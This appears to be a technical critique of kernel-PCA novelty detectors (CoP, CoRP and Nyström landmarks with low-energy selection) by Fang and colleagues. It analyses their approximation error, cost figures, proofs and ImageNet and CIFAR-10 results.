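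The autoencoder does about 2 points worse than CoP. Fang and colleagues suggest that it learns to reproduce ordinary features accurately without learning to reproduce novel ones badly. But the training objective they give for it uses raw features, on which ordinary PCA has an FPR95 of 84%. If they did train it that way, a nonlinear model removed most of the linear detector's disadvantage without normalisation, which would be further reason to doubt that the cosine kernel is necessary.

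## Approximating the kernel with random Fourier features

Even with 32-bit numbers, the kernel matrix for the ImageNet-1K training set takes up about 6.6 terabytes, more than 250 times the memory of the 24 GB graphics card that Fang and colleagues used for their experiments. CoRP, their detector with a Gaussian kernel on normalised features, never forms this matrix. It computes 4,096 coordinates for each image to replace the infinitely many coordinates of the kernel space, then runs ordinary PCA on them. The covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries, about 98,000 times fewer than the kernel matrix.

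### A kernel value as an average of cosines

The coordinates come from a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It applies to shift-invariant kernels, whose value depends only on the difference x − y. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of this difference is a positive definite kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. Sriperumbudur and Sterge (2017), in *Approximate Kernel PCA Using Random Features*, write out what this means for a kernel that equals 1 when the points coincide. The measure is then a probability distribution, and

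k(x, y) = the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over random vectors ω from that distribution.

Each vector ω is called a frequency because it sets the direction of the cosine wave and how quickly it oscillates. If x and y are close together, almost every cosine is near 1, and so is the average. If they are far apart, positive and negative cosines largely cancel.

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), the frequencies ω follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance 2γI. In one dimension, the average of cos(ωd) over a normal ω with mean zero and variance s² is exp(−s²d²/2), which equals the kernel exp(−γd²) for inputs a distance d apart when s² = 2γ. A wider kernel has a smaller γ and therefore uses lower frequencies.

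For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and the two points are 1 apart on a line. The exact kernel value is 0.607. If four draws of ω are 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 1.9, their cosines are 0.96, 0.45, 0.70 and −0.32, with an average of 0.45. Four frequencies give a poor estimate, but the average approaches 0.607 as more are drawn.

Fang and colleagues write the distribution as N(0, √(2γ)I) in both papers. Statisticians usually put the covariance in the second position, but √(2γ) is the standard deviation. A programmer who took it for the variance would get a Gaussian kernel with √(γ/2) in place of γ. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, but the effective γ would be 1.6 at γ = 5 and 0.07 at γ = 0.01.

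### From cosines to coordinates

PCA needs coordinates for each point separately, so the cosine of a difference has to become a product of a number that depends only on x and one that depends only on y. Sriperumbudur and Sterge use the identity

cos(ω·(x − y)) = cos(ω·x) cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·y)

which gives each point two coordinates per frequency, a cosine and a sine. Fang and colleagues use the other common version, with one coordinate per frequency and a random phase u between 0 and 2π:

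φᵢ(z) = √(2/M) cos(ωᵢ·z + uᵢ), for i = 1, …, M

The product of two such coordinates is (1/M) times the sum of cos(ω·(x − y)) and cos(ω·(x + y) + 2u). The second cosine averages to zero over the random phase u, so the inner product of two mapped points equals the kernel value on average.

Other kernels need different random coordinates. For the Laplacian kernel, the frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional extreme values. The polynomial kernel is not shift-invariant, so Fang and colleagues approximated it with a different random method, Tensor Sketch. The cosine-Gaussian kernel is not shift-invariant in the raw features either, but it becomes so once the features have length 1, so CoRP normalises them before it computes any cosines.

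### The error for one pair of points

With random phases, the approximate kernel value is an average of M independent terms, 2 cos(ωᵢ·x + uᵢ) cos(ωᵢ·y + uᵢ), each with mean equal to the exact kernel value k. For a Gaussian kernel, the variance of one term is 1 − k² + k⁴/2. This is never more than 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 1/√M. Halving the error takes four times as many coordinates. At M = 4,096, the standard error is at most 1/64, or about 0.016, and this bound is the same whether the network has 512 features or 2,048.

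Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error without any assumption about the kernel. Since each term lies between −2 and 2,

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Mε²/8)

At M = 4,096, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 2e^(−5.12), or 1.2%. The true chance is far smaller, because 0.1 is more than six standard errors.

The version with cosine and sine pairs is more accurate for the same number of coordinates, even though it uses only half as many frequencies. Its standard error is (1 − k²)/√M, which vanishes for identical points. At M = 4,096 the two compare as follows:

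| Exact kernel value | Standard error, random phases | Standard error, cosine and sine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0 |

The gap is widest for similar points, and neighbouring training points determine the fine shape of the region that kernel PCA learns. CoRP could switch to pairs without extra computation, but it is not known whether this would improve detection.

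### CoRP step by step

Training needs only in-distribution data.

1. Draw M frequencies, each a vector of m numbers with mean zero and variance 2γ, where m is the number of network features.
2. Draw M phases uniformly between 0 and 2π.
3. Divide each training feature vector by its length.
4. Compute the M cosine coordinates of every normalised vector.
5. Average the mapped vectors to get their mean, and add up their M-by-M covariance matrix.
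6. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix and keep the q with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of U.

To score a new input, the detector normalises the input's features, computes the M coordinates with the same frequencies and phases as in training, and computes their residual as in linear PCA.

In step 5, the program can add each batch of images to the covariance matrix and then discard it, so the mapped vectors don't all have to be in memory at once. Steps 4 and 5 take most of the training time. For ImageNet-1K and M = 4,096, forming the covariance matrix takes about 2 × 10¹³ multiplications, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁰ times a modest constant for finding the eigenvectors.

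CoRP draws its frequencies at random, so two runs on the same data produce different detectors. Fang and colleagues give no error bars because, they argue, the networks are already trained and PCA is deterministic. This reasoning holds for CoP, which has no random step, but not for CoRP. Without results from several draws, it is hard to know whether a difference of about a point between CoRP and another detector would persist with new frequencies.

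### What scoring costs

Fang and colleagues report that scoring an input takes O(1) time and memory with CoP and O(M) with CoRP, compared with O(N) for a nearest-neighbour search over N training images. Neither detector becomes slower or larger as N grows, but the notation omits the number of features m and the number of components q, which are both in the hundreds or thousands here.

CoP projects a vector of m numbers onto q directions, which takes m × q multiplications. CoRP first computes M inner products of length m and then projects the result onto q directions, so it needs M × (m + q) multiplications.

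The reported storage makes it possible to work out q. For ResNet50, CoP takes up 22 MiB, which corresponds to about 1,400 directions of 2,048 entries each, at eight bytes per entry. (Four-byte entries are ruled out, because even all 2,048 directions would then fit into 16 MiB.) CoRP's 29 MiB corresponds to about 930 directions of 4,096 entries. These values give the multiplication counts in the table. The times and storage are those of Fang and colleagues:

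| Detector | Multiplications per input | Time per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.6 billion, if it compares every pair | 15.6 ms | 20 GiB |
| CoP | 2.9 million | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
| CoRP, 2024 paper | 3.8 million for the projection alone | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |
| CoRP, 2025 paper | 12.2 million with the cosine coordinates | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |

The two papers describe the same detector with the same M, but the later figures of Fang and colleagues are about five times as high for time and three times as high for storage. The storage figures differ because the 2024 figure covers only the matrix U and the mean, while a working detector must also store its frequencies. These form a table of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, which takes up exactly 64 MiB at eight bytes each and accounts for the increase from 29 to 93 MiB.

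The 2024 time may leave out the cosine coordinates in the same way, since the paper describes it as the time for calculating the reconstruction error. This would explain a factor of two or three, depending on how the program computes the residual, but not the whole difference. The 2025 figures are the safer estimate of the time and storage a complete detector needs. By those figures, CoRP is still more than 30 times as fast as the nearest-neighbour search and uses less than 1% of the storage. ResNet50 needs about four billion multiplications to classify an image, so either version of CoRP adds little to the total computation.

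### How many random features are enough

In experiments on CIFAR10 and ImageNet-1K, Fang and colleagues varied M while keeping γ and the explained variance ratio fixed. Detection improved as M grew, which they attribute to a better approximation of the Gaussian kernel. Because finding the eigenvectors of a larger matrix takes longer, they set M to four times the number of network features for CIFAR10 and twice the number for ImageNet-1K. This gives 2,048 coordinates for ResNet18, 4,096 for ResNet50 and 2,560 for MobileNet.

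A small M can also shrink the residual of a novel input. If the input has kernel values near zero with every training point, its mapped point in the exact kernel space is almost perpendicular to all of theirs. Random features instead map it to a vector with a nearly random direction in M dimensions, so on average a share q/M of its squared length falls inside the principal subspace by chance. With q = 930 and M = 4,096, the detector would lose 23% of the squared residual of such an input, and with M = 2,048 it would lose 45%. Normalised features produce kernel values this small only if γ is large, so CoRP's actual loss may be lower.

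Theory offers some guidance on M, but not enough to choose it. The bound for one pair can't determine M, because kernel PCA combines about 800 billion pairs of ImageNet images that all share the same frequencies. In 2014, Lopez-Paz and colleagues bounded the error of the whole kernel matrix, but Sriperumbudur and Sterge consider their bound too loose. It shrinks to zero only if M grows faster than the number of training points n, and random features would then save no computation.

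Sriperumbudur and Sterge instead ask how well the learned subspace reconstructs new data from the training distribution. If the eigenvalues in the exact kernel space fall as a power of their rank, a number of random features proportional to n^(2/3) is enough for the reconstruction error to shrink as fast as in exact kernel PCA. If they fall exponentially, √n is enough. Sriperumbudur and Sterge also compare the estimated subspaces directly and find that accuracy suffers when M is below √n. For ImageNet-1K, √n is about 1,130 and n^(2/3) about 11,800. CoRP's 4,096 features lie between the two, but the theorems hold only up to constant factors, so this comparison is at best a rough check.

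Their estimate of the savings is also somewhat optimistic. They count the M³ operations for finding the eigenvectors, or n^(3/2) when M = √n, but not the n × M² operations for forming the covariance matrix, which come to n². The total is still far below the n³ of exact kernel PCA.

In *Streaming Kernel PCA with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})$ Random Features*, Ullah, Mianjy and colleagues (2018) measure how much less variance the learned subspace captures on new data than the best possible subspace with the same number of components. This shortfall equals the excess in the mean squared residual, so it is close to what a detector needs. They show that, for q components and n training samples, about q√n log n random features keep the shortfall at the order of 1/√n, provided that certain eigenvalues fall quickly enough. On ImageNet-1K, this expression comes to about 16,000 for one component and, for 930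 components, about 15 million, which is more than ten times the number of training images. The theorem shows how the requirement grows with n, but it does not justify using 4,096 features with as many components as CoRP keeps.

PCA in the approximate space can find a subspace that does not correspond to a true projection in the original kernel space. Ullah and colleagues also prove that the output of their algorithms approaches such a projection. One of these algorithms, based on a classical method by Oja, reads the training points one at a time and updates the q directions after each. It stores M × q numbers instead of forming the M-by-M covariance matrix. *Streaming Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Ghashami, Perry and Phillips, 2015) combines random features with matrix sketching, which keeps a small running summary of the data, so memory grows only with the logarithm of n. At M =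 4,096, the covariance matrix takes up 128 MiB in 64-bit numbers, so CoRP has little need for either method. They would matter with hundreds of thousands of random features.

All these guarantees concern average errors on data from the training distribution. A novelty detector also depends on the residuals of inputs from other distributions, which the averages do not cover. The bound for a single pair of inputs holds for novel inputs too, but it limits only the error in the pair's kernel value.

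### Do explicit coordinates detect better than the kernel matrix?

Fang and colleagues conclude from their experiment with 5,000 CIFAR10 training images that explicit coordinates detect novel inputs better than the kernel matrix and need less computing power. They computed a residual from the kernel matrix at various explained variance ratios and compared its average FPR95 with the best values for CoP and CoRP. The kernel-matrix version did worse for both kernels.

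The conclusion about detection rests on the formula that they used for the kernel-matrix version, which they call Proposition 2:

e(z) = ‖Aᵀk_z‖

Here k_z contains the kernel values between the new input and the training points, and the columns of A are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Unlike the complete residual, the formula omits centring, division by √λ, and the part of the input outside the span of the training points.

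The appendix to the 2024 paper proves only Proposition 1, which equates the residual with the length of the projection onto all discarded components. The 2025 appendix tries to prove Proposition 2 by repeating that derivation for a mapping into a finite-dimensional space, then asserting that the usual kernel calculation converts the projection into one onto the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. This assertion is wrong because it skips the division and omits the part outside the span.

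The missing division alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are 100 training points and two discarded components, with eigenvalues 100 and 1. The average squared projection of a training point is then 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Even with centred kernel values, Proposition 2 multiplies each squared projection by its eigenvalue:

| Input | Squared projection, eigenvalue 100 | Squared projection, eigenvalue 1 | Squared residual | Squared score from Proposition 2 |
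|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 100.01 |
| Novel | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 51 |

The novel input is a hundred times the average on the second component. It is the more unusual of the two by the residual, but the more ordinary by Proposition 2.

The results for the cosine kernel show that the experiment cannot be a test of exact kernel PCA. CoP is exact kernel PCA with the cosine kernel, so a correct calculation from the kernel matrix, with the same images and the same q, would give every input the same residual as CoP. Any gap between the two must come from the formula, different settings or rounding errors, and is not evidence that explicit coordinates are better.

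For the Gaussian kernel, CoRP's coordinates are only approximate, so its detection performance could really differ from that of exact kernel PCA. But Fang and colleagues also found that detection improves as M increases, and they attributed this to convergence to the exact Gaussian kernel. If so, exact kernel PCA should do at least about as well as CoRP on the same images, but they concluded the opposite from the 5,000-image experiment.

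The 2025 paper calls the result of Proposition 2 the "exact" reconstruction error and uses it as the standard for judging approximations. Fang and colleagues report that the residuals from random features differ from it only slightly, on both ordinary and novel data. Since the standard is incomplete, this agreement does not establish that CoRP is close to exact kernel PCA. The agreement also fits poorly with the earlier finding that the same formula detects novel inputs less well, although small differences in residuals can change how inputs rank.

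A proper comparison would take little computing power. For 5,000 images, the kernel matrix has 25 million entries and takes up 200 MB in 64-bit numbers, so Hoffmann's complete formula would run on an ordinary computer. CoRP would have to use the same images, γ and explained variance ratio. Repeating it with several draws of the frequencies would show how much of any remaining difference is due to chance.

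## Approximating the kernel with landmark points

The Nyström approximation builds its coordinates from the training data, whereas CoRP uses the same cosine functions for any training data. Each coordinate is computed from the kernel values between a point and a few chosen training points, called landmarks. The technique dates from 1930, as a way to solve integral equations. Williams and Seeger (2001), in *Using the Nystroem Method to Speed Up Kernel Machines*, adapted it to kernel methods. They solved the eigenvector problem for M of the n training points and extended the solution to the rest, which reduces the computation from order n³ to order M²n. On two datasets, they could make M much smaller than n without a significant loss of accuracy.

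### The Nyström mapping

The mapping takes four steps:

1. Choose M landmarks ℓ₁, …, ℓ_M from the training data.
2. Compute the M-by-M matrix L of kernel values between landmarks.
3. Find its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_M, each of length 1, and its eigenvalues d₁, …, d_M.
4. For any point z, compute the M kernel values k(ℓᵢ, z) and combine them into M coordinates:

ψⱼ(z) = (1/√dⱼ) Σᵢ vⱼᵢ k(ℓᵢ, z)

Here vⱼᵢ is the i-th entry of vⱼ. This is the kernel PCA projection formula without centring, applied to the landmarks alone. The combinations (1/√dⱼ) Σᵢ vⱼᵢφ(ℓᵢ) are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the mapped landmarks, and ψⱼ(z) is the projection of φ(z) onto the j-th of them. The vector ψ(z) therefore gives the coordinates of the point in that span nearest to φ(z).

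The detector maps all the training images in this way, runs ordinary PCA on the M coordinates and scores a new input by its residual. Every training image contributes to the mean and the components, but the landmarks determine which directions in kernel space the components can take.

For example, take the landmarks (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.5. The squared distance between them is 2, so L has 1 on the diagonal and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues 1.368 and 0.632. If a point has kernel values k₁ and k₂ with the two landmarks, it maps to

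ψ(z) = (0.605 (k₁ + k₂), 0.889 (k₁ − k₂))

| Input | k₁, k₂ | Mapped point | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a landmark | 1, 0.368 | (0.83, 0.56) | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.746, 0.746 | (0.90, 0) | 0.81 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.368, 0.368 | (0.44, 0) | 0.20 |
| (−0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0.181, 0.181 | (0.22, 0) | 0.05 |

The inner product of the first two mapped points is 0.746, exactly their kernel value. The approximation is always exact if one of the two points is a landmark. For the second and third points, the inner product is 0.401, while the true kernel value is 0.368.

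### The part outside the landmarks' span

Every φ(z) has length 1 under a Gaussian kernel, and a projection can only shorten a vector, so ψ(z) has a squared length of at most 1. The shortfall is the squared distance from φ(z) to the landmarks' span:

δ(z) = 1 − ‖ψ(z)‖²

It is zero at a landmark and close to 1 for a point whose kernel values with all the landmarks are nearly zero. Chapel and Friguet used the same quantity as their novelty score, with every training point as a landmark.

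Fang and colleagues compute the residual from ψ(z) alone, so their score omits the shortfall. Hallgren (2021), in *Kernel PCA with the Nyström method*, separates the two errors for the training data. The discarded eigenvalues measure the variation left over inside the span, whereas the full reconstruction error is the total variance in kernel space minus the variance along the kept components. The two are equal in exact kernel PCA, but the full error is usually larger when landmarks are used.

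The omission can give a novel input a residual of 0. Suppose the ordinary data in the example consist of the two landmarks and 1,000 inputs spread along the arc from (0.71, 0.71, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Every input on the arc is equally far from both landmarks, so its second coordinate is 0. About 97% of the variance lies along the first coordinate, so PCA with q = 1 keeps only that coordinate. The residual is the absolute value of the second coordinate, which is 0.56 for each landmark and 0 for every input on the arc. It is also 0 for the novel input (−0.71, −0.71, 0), which points away from all the ordinary data.

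This input is closer to the origin of the mapped space than any ordinary input, but the fitted PCA model includes movement towards the origin as ordinary variation. This can happen whenever the landmarks cover some ordinary inputs much better than others.

Adding δ(z) to the squared residual gives the full squared distance from φ(z) to the subspace, provided the mean also lies in the landmarks' span. The hidden input then scores 0.95, compared with 0.32 for the landmarks and between 0.19 and 0.80 along the arc. The correction takes only M extra multiplications per input, since the detector already has ψ(z). However, it also raises the scores of ordinary inputs far from every landmark, such as (0, 0, 1), which scores 0.80, so it works well only if the landmarks cover the ordinary data. Fang and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

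Adding landmarks reduces the shortfall, but even with every training point as a landmark, the score would omit the part of a new input's exact residual that lies outside the span of the training points in feature space. The score can therefore be very low for inputs far from the training data.

### How normalisation limits the damage

If d is the distance from z to its nearest landmark, the kernel value between them is exp(−γd²). Projecting φ(z) onto that single landmark already captures the square of this value, so

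δ(z) ≤ 1 − exp(−2γd²)

With raw features, d has no upper limit. When an input is far enough away, all its kernel values are practically zero, and so is ψ(z). All distant inputs therefore map to practically the same point and receive practically the same score, which may be low.

Cosine normalisation keeps the distance d at 2 or less, so at γ = 0.5 the kernel values stay well above zero and inputs in different directions generally still get different coordinates. This helps only partly, because the bound on the shortfall rises from 0.22 at d = 0.5 to 0.98 at d = 2. The benefit also depends on γ. At γ = 5, two perpendicular feature vectors have a kernel value of 0.00005, and inputs far from the landmarks again collapse towards a single point.

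Random Fourier features don't have this problem, because they give every mapped point a length of about 1.

### Choosing low-energy landmarks

Most users of the Nyström method choose landmarks at random, as *Improved Nyström Low-Rank Approximation and Error Analysis* notes. Fang and colleagues instead compute the energy of every training image from the classifier's outputs f₁, …, f_C:

E = T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

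T is a constant called the temperature. The landmarks are the M images with the lowest energy. For ImageNet-1K, M is 2,048, or 0.16% of the training set.

Choosing low-energy landmarks is meant to pick the training images the classifier is least sure about. With T = 1 and three classes, the outputs (10, 1, 1) have an energy of 10.0, and the less decisive (4, 3.5, 3.5) have an energy of 4.8. But energy also depends on the size of the outputs. The outputs (10, 10, 10) are the same for every class, yet their energy is 11.1, the highest of the three. Since longer feature vectors tend to produce larger outputs, low-energy landmarks probably include images with short feature vectors as well as images that are hard to classify. Some may be mislabelled or damaged.

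CoP and CoRP need only the feature vectors, whereas this detector also uses the classifier's last layer to select its landmarks. The classifier's outputs for the training images therefore determine the coordinates in which the detector measures a new input, although the outputs for the new input are not used to compute its score. A comparison with CoRP varies both the approximation method and the information available to the detector.

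### The coverage argument

Fang and colleagues defend their choice of landmarks by arguing that the distance from a point to nearby landmarks controls its reconstruction error, so the largest gap between landmarks determines the alarm threshold. Uniform sampling puts most landmarks where the data are dense and leaves large gaps near the sparse boundary of the ordinary data. Moving landmarks to the boundary shrinks the largest gap and lowers the threshold, so the detector accepts a smaller region and fewer novel inputs. Proposition 1 of their 2025 paper states this conclusion, but the paper gives no proof or explicit bound on the threshold.

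The bound above limits the shortfall for inputs close to a landmark, but the score leaves out the shortfall and keeps only the residual, which is not limited in this way. In the example, the landmarks themselves have a residual of 0.56, while the input farthest from both has a residual of 0. The coverage argument would support a detector that included the shortfall better than it supports this one.

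The largest gap also does not necessarily determine the threshold. FPR95 allows 5% false alarms, so a sparse region containing 2% of the ordinary inputs may not affect the threshold.

Low-energy sampling may not shrink the largest gap either. Suppose ordinary inputs fill a line from 0 to 10, with eleven landmarks spaced one unit apart, so that no input is more than 0.5 from a landmark. If all eleven landmarks move into the first and last units of the line, they cover the boundary well, but the midpoint is now at least 4 from the nearest landmark. Fang and colleagues take all their landmarks from the low-energy end, so their method could leave a similar gap among typical images. To reduce the largest gap, one could repeatedly add the training point farthest from the existing landmarks, which requires no classifier.

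Detection improves only if the residuals of ordinary inputs fall relative to those of novel inputs, but landmarks at the boundary could lower both. Even a lower threshold would not show an improvement, because halving every residual also halves the threshold without changing any decision.

### The effect of landmark choice on ImageNet

The experimental support for low-energy landmarks is stronger than the argument for them. Fang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing landmarks for the Gaussian kernel on normalised ResNet50 features. The table gives the FPR95 for each set of novel images, with CoP and CoRP for reference:

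| Novel images | CoP | CoRP | High-energy landmarks | Uniform landmarks | Low-energy landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 67.25% | 50.07% | 67.04% | 52.28% | 38.61% |
| SUN (scenes) | 75.53% | 62.56% | 75.47% | 61.50% | 43.47% |
| Places (scenes) | 82.48% | 72.76% | 82.43% | 73.59% | 57.35% |
| Textures | 8.33% | 9.02% | 7.98% | 12.38% | 13.16% |
| Average | 58.40% | 48.60% | 58.23% | 49.94% | 38.15% |

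Low-energy landmarks lower the average FPR95 by almost 12 percentage points compared with uniformly sampled ones, and raise the average AUROC from 87.17% to 91.02%. Fang and colleagues report only one result for uniform sampling, without the spread over repeated draws, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large on three of the four sets.

Uniform landmarks do slightly worse on average than the random features in CoRP. This weakens the claim by Fang and colleagues that the method detects better than random features because it depends on the data. For this kernel and network, building coordinates from the data does not improve detection by itself, and only low-energy landmarks do better than CoRP. The one advantage of uniform sampling is that it nearly matches CoRP with 2,048 coordinates instead of 4,096.

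With high-energy landmarks, the results are within 0.4 percentage points of CoP's on every set. A very wide Gaussian kernel would have this effect, because it reduces the detector to CoP. Fang and colleagues do not say whether they chose γ separately for each kind of landmark. If they did choose it separately, a wide kernel may have worked best with high-energy landmarks. If they used one γ throughout, something else must have cancelled the kernel's effect.

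Energy alone has an FPR95 12 to 18 points lower than CoP's on the species and scene photographs, but a much higher one on textures (54% compared with 8%). Low-energy landmarks show the same pattern, improving on uniform ones in the three sets where energy is the better detector and doing slightly worse on textures. This suggests that selecting landmarks by energy brings some of the classifier's information into the score.

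The shortfall could also explain why low-energy landmarks help. A novel input far from every landmark has a short mapped vector, so most of its squared length lies in the part that the score ignores. If low-energy images resemble novel inputs more than typical images do, using them as landmarks gives novel inputs larger kernel values and longer mapped vectors, which can leave larger residuals. Novel inputs would then be easier to detect, whether or not the landmarks cover ordinary data better. Repeating the comparison with the shortfall included in the score would test this explanation. If it is right, uniform landmarks should gain more than low-energy ones.

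### Costs and settings

With ResNet50 and 2,048 landmarks, Fang and colleagues report that scoring a new input takes 0.212 milliseconds and 83 MiB of storage. If each number takes eight bytes, the landmarks take up 32 MiB and the eigenvectors of their kernel matrix another 32 MiB. The remaining 19 MiB correspond to about 1,200 principal components. CoRP takes about twice as long and needs slightly more storage.

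Fang and colleagues describe the amount of computation as proportional to M, but combining the kernel values into coordinates takes M² multiplications. With M = 2,048, each input needs about 4.2 million multiplications for the kernel values, 4.2 million for the coordinates and 2.5 million for the projection. The total is 10.9 million, about 11% below CoRP's 12.2 million, so fewer multiplications alone cannot explain why the method takes half the time.

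Detection improves with more landmarks, and 1,024 low-energy landmarks do better than 4,096 random features. This comparison again changes both the approximation and the use of energy, so it doesn't show that 1,024 uniformly drawn landmarks would be enough to beat the random features.

The landmark version is also much more sensitive to γ. Fang and colleagues suggest that an approximation based on selected images needs a more precisely chosen kernel. The shortfall may be part of the reason. In the two-landmark example, the input halfway between the landmarks has a shortfall of 0.19 at γ = 0.5 and 0.99 at γ = 5, where the mapping discards almost the whole vector. A very small γ magnifies rounding errors, because the landmarks' kernel matrix then has eigenvalues close to zero and the mapping divides by their square roots.

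Fang and colleagues show this sensitivity using error rates on the novel test images. Without such images, a good γ is harder to find, so the greater sensitivity is a practical disadvantage.

The number of components matters too. With landmarks, Fang and colleagues recommend keeping more than 99% of the variance, while CoRP does better with a smaller share. The 99% refers only to variance within the landmarks' span. If that span contains 80% of the total variance in kernel space, components that explain 99% of the variance within it explain only about 79% of the total.

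### Statistical theory for random landmarks

In *Gain with no Pain*, Sterge, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2019) say they give the first proof that Nyström sampling can let PCA use much less computation without losing statistical accuracy. Their analysis assumes that the mapped data have mean zero, which is never true for a Gaussian kernel because all its values are positive.

Sterge and Sriperumbudur (2021) remove this assumption in *Statistical Optimality and Computational Efficiency of Nyström Kernel PCA*. They draw landmarks uniformly without replacement and measure the mean squared residual on new data from the training distribution, including the part outside the landmarks' span. Suppose the eigenvalues in kernel space fall as 1/i^α, where i is their rank, and PCA keeps n^(θ/α) components, with θ below 1. Then a number of landmarks proportional to n^θ log n is enough for the residual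 to shrink as fast as in exact kernel PCA.

For ImageNet-1K with α = 2 and θ = 0.5, this means about 34 components and 16,000 landmarks, up to a constant factor. A detector that keeps 1,200 components would have a θ slightly above 1, where the theorem requires about a million landmarks. The real eigenvalues may fall faster, but the theorem does not directly justify using 2,048 landmarks with so many components.

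Sterge and Sriperumbudur also compare landmarks with random features, using a weaker measure of error that applies to both. They find that Nyström kernel PCA has a smaller reconstruction error and needs less computation. The uniform landmarks of Fang and colleagues show no such advantage in detection. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the reconstruction of ordinary data.

Hallgren objects to how Sterge and Sriperumbudur centre the data, because their components do not maximise the variance and using every training point as a landmark does not recover standard kernel PCA. The original Nyström formulas give eigenvectors that are not perpendicular to one another. Hallgren derives components that avoid both problems. Ordinary PCA on the coordinates ψ(z) also avoids them, because these coordinates preserve lengths and angles within the landmarks' span.

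Hallgren also bounds how much the landmark approximation increases the reconstruction error on the training data relative to exact kernel PCA. The bound depends only on the kernel's maximum value, the eigenvalues of the landmarks' kernel matrix, M and n, so computing it doesn't require the full kernel matrix. It again assumes that the mapped data have mean zero, and also that the landmarks are drawn at random.

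None of these guarantees covers low-energy sampling. The proofs rely on a random sample of landmarks resembling the whole training set. The 2,048 images with the lowest energy are an extreme selection, and their kernel matrix may provide little information about the other 99.84%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the kernel is no longer their main concern and that they want landmarks that help separate novel inputs from ordinary ones. The theorems bound the average error on ordinary data, not how well the landmarks achieve this separation.

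## Measured results for nonlinear and linear residuals

Fang and colleagues tested their detectors on the same ResNet50 features and the same four sets of novel images, so the gain over ordinary PCA can be divided among normalisation, the Gaussian kernel and the low-energy landmarks.

### The ImageNet gain, step by step

Each row adds one change to the row before it. The figures are averages over the four sets:

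| Detector | FPR95 | Change | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 84.41% | | 57.46% | |
| CoP (adds normalisation) | 58.40% | −26.01 | 83.86% | +26.40 |
| CoRP (adds the Gaussian kernel) | 48.60% | −9.80 | 87.53% | +3.67 |
| Low-energy landmarks instead of random features | 38.15% | −10.45 | 91.02% | +3.49 |

Normalisation accounts for 56% of the total fall in FPR95 and 79% of the rise in AUROC. The Gaussian kernel accounts for 21% and 11%, and the landmarks for 23% and 10%. These later steps matter more for FPR95 because CoP already ranks most pairs of inputs correctly but still accepts many novel inputs at the 95% threshold.

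The last step changes both the approximation and the information available to the detector. Going through uniformly drawn landmarks first separates the two effects. With those landmarks, the kernel lowers FPR95 by 8.5 points relative to CoP, and selecting landmarks by energy lowers it by another 11.8. On either route, the nonlinear model lowers FPR95 by 8 to 10 points, about a third of the reduction from normalisation.

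These shares also depend on the order of the steps. If the Gaussian kernel were applied first and normalisation second, FPR95 would rise from 84% to 95% and then fall to 49%, so all of the improvement would be attributed to normalisation and the kernel would appear to make detection worse. That order is a poor basis for dividing the improvement, because the kernel on raw features probably had an unsuitable γ.

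A reliable result for raw features with a Gaussian kernel and landmarks would help here, but the averages that Fang and colleagues reported in 2025 (38.15% and 35.44%) are incompatible and probably a misprint. On the texture images alone, the reported FPR95 of 24.82% requires an AUROC of at least 71%, but the reported AUROC is 42.32%. Reversing the sign of the score when computing the AUROC would give 57.68%, which is still too low.

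The averages hide large differences between the four sets, as the AUROCs show:

| Novel images | PCA | CoP | CoRP | Low-energy landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 52.01% | 83.41% | 89.32% | 91.18% |
| SUN (scenes) | 44.86% | 79.93% | 83.74% | 90.20% |
| Places (scenes) | 45.19% | 73.83% | 78.91% | 85.30% |
| Textures | 87.77% | 98.29% | 98.14% | 97.41% |

The kernel does not help on textures, where CoP has an FPR95 of 8.33% and CoRP 9.02%. The difference is 39 images out of 5,640 and might disappear with another draw of the random frequencies. Textures are also the only set that ordinary PCA detects well. Their features seem to lie outside the linear subspace of the ordinary data, so a linear model already detects them, leaving little for a nonlinear model to improve.

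The nonlinear model does not beat every simpler score. CoRP has an FPR95 of 63% and 73% on the two sets of scenes, while the energy score, which needs no model of the features, has 59% and 65%. ReAct, which clips large feature values, averages 31.43% on its own. This is a better average than low-energy landmarks achieve, but ReAct does much worse on textures (47% compared with 13%).

### CIFAR-10

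CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. On a ResNet18 with standard training, Fang and colleagues obtained these FPR95 values:

| Novel images | Nearest neighbours | CoP | CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.53% | 11.56% | 20.68% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 25.29% | 23.24% | 19.19% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 25.55% | 53.71% | 21.49% |
| Textures | 27.57% | 26.28% | 21.61% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 50.90% | 74.11% | 53.73% |
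| Average | 30.77% | 37.78% | 27.34% |

CoRP's average error rate is 10.4 points lower than CoP's, about the same margin as on ImageNet, but the difference comes entirely from iSUN and Places365. Over the other three sets, the two detectors average 20.4% and 20.5%. On house numbers, CoP's error rate is little more than half of CoRP's.

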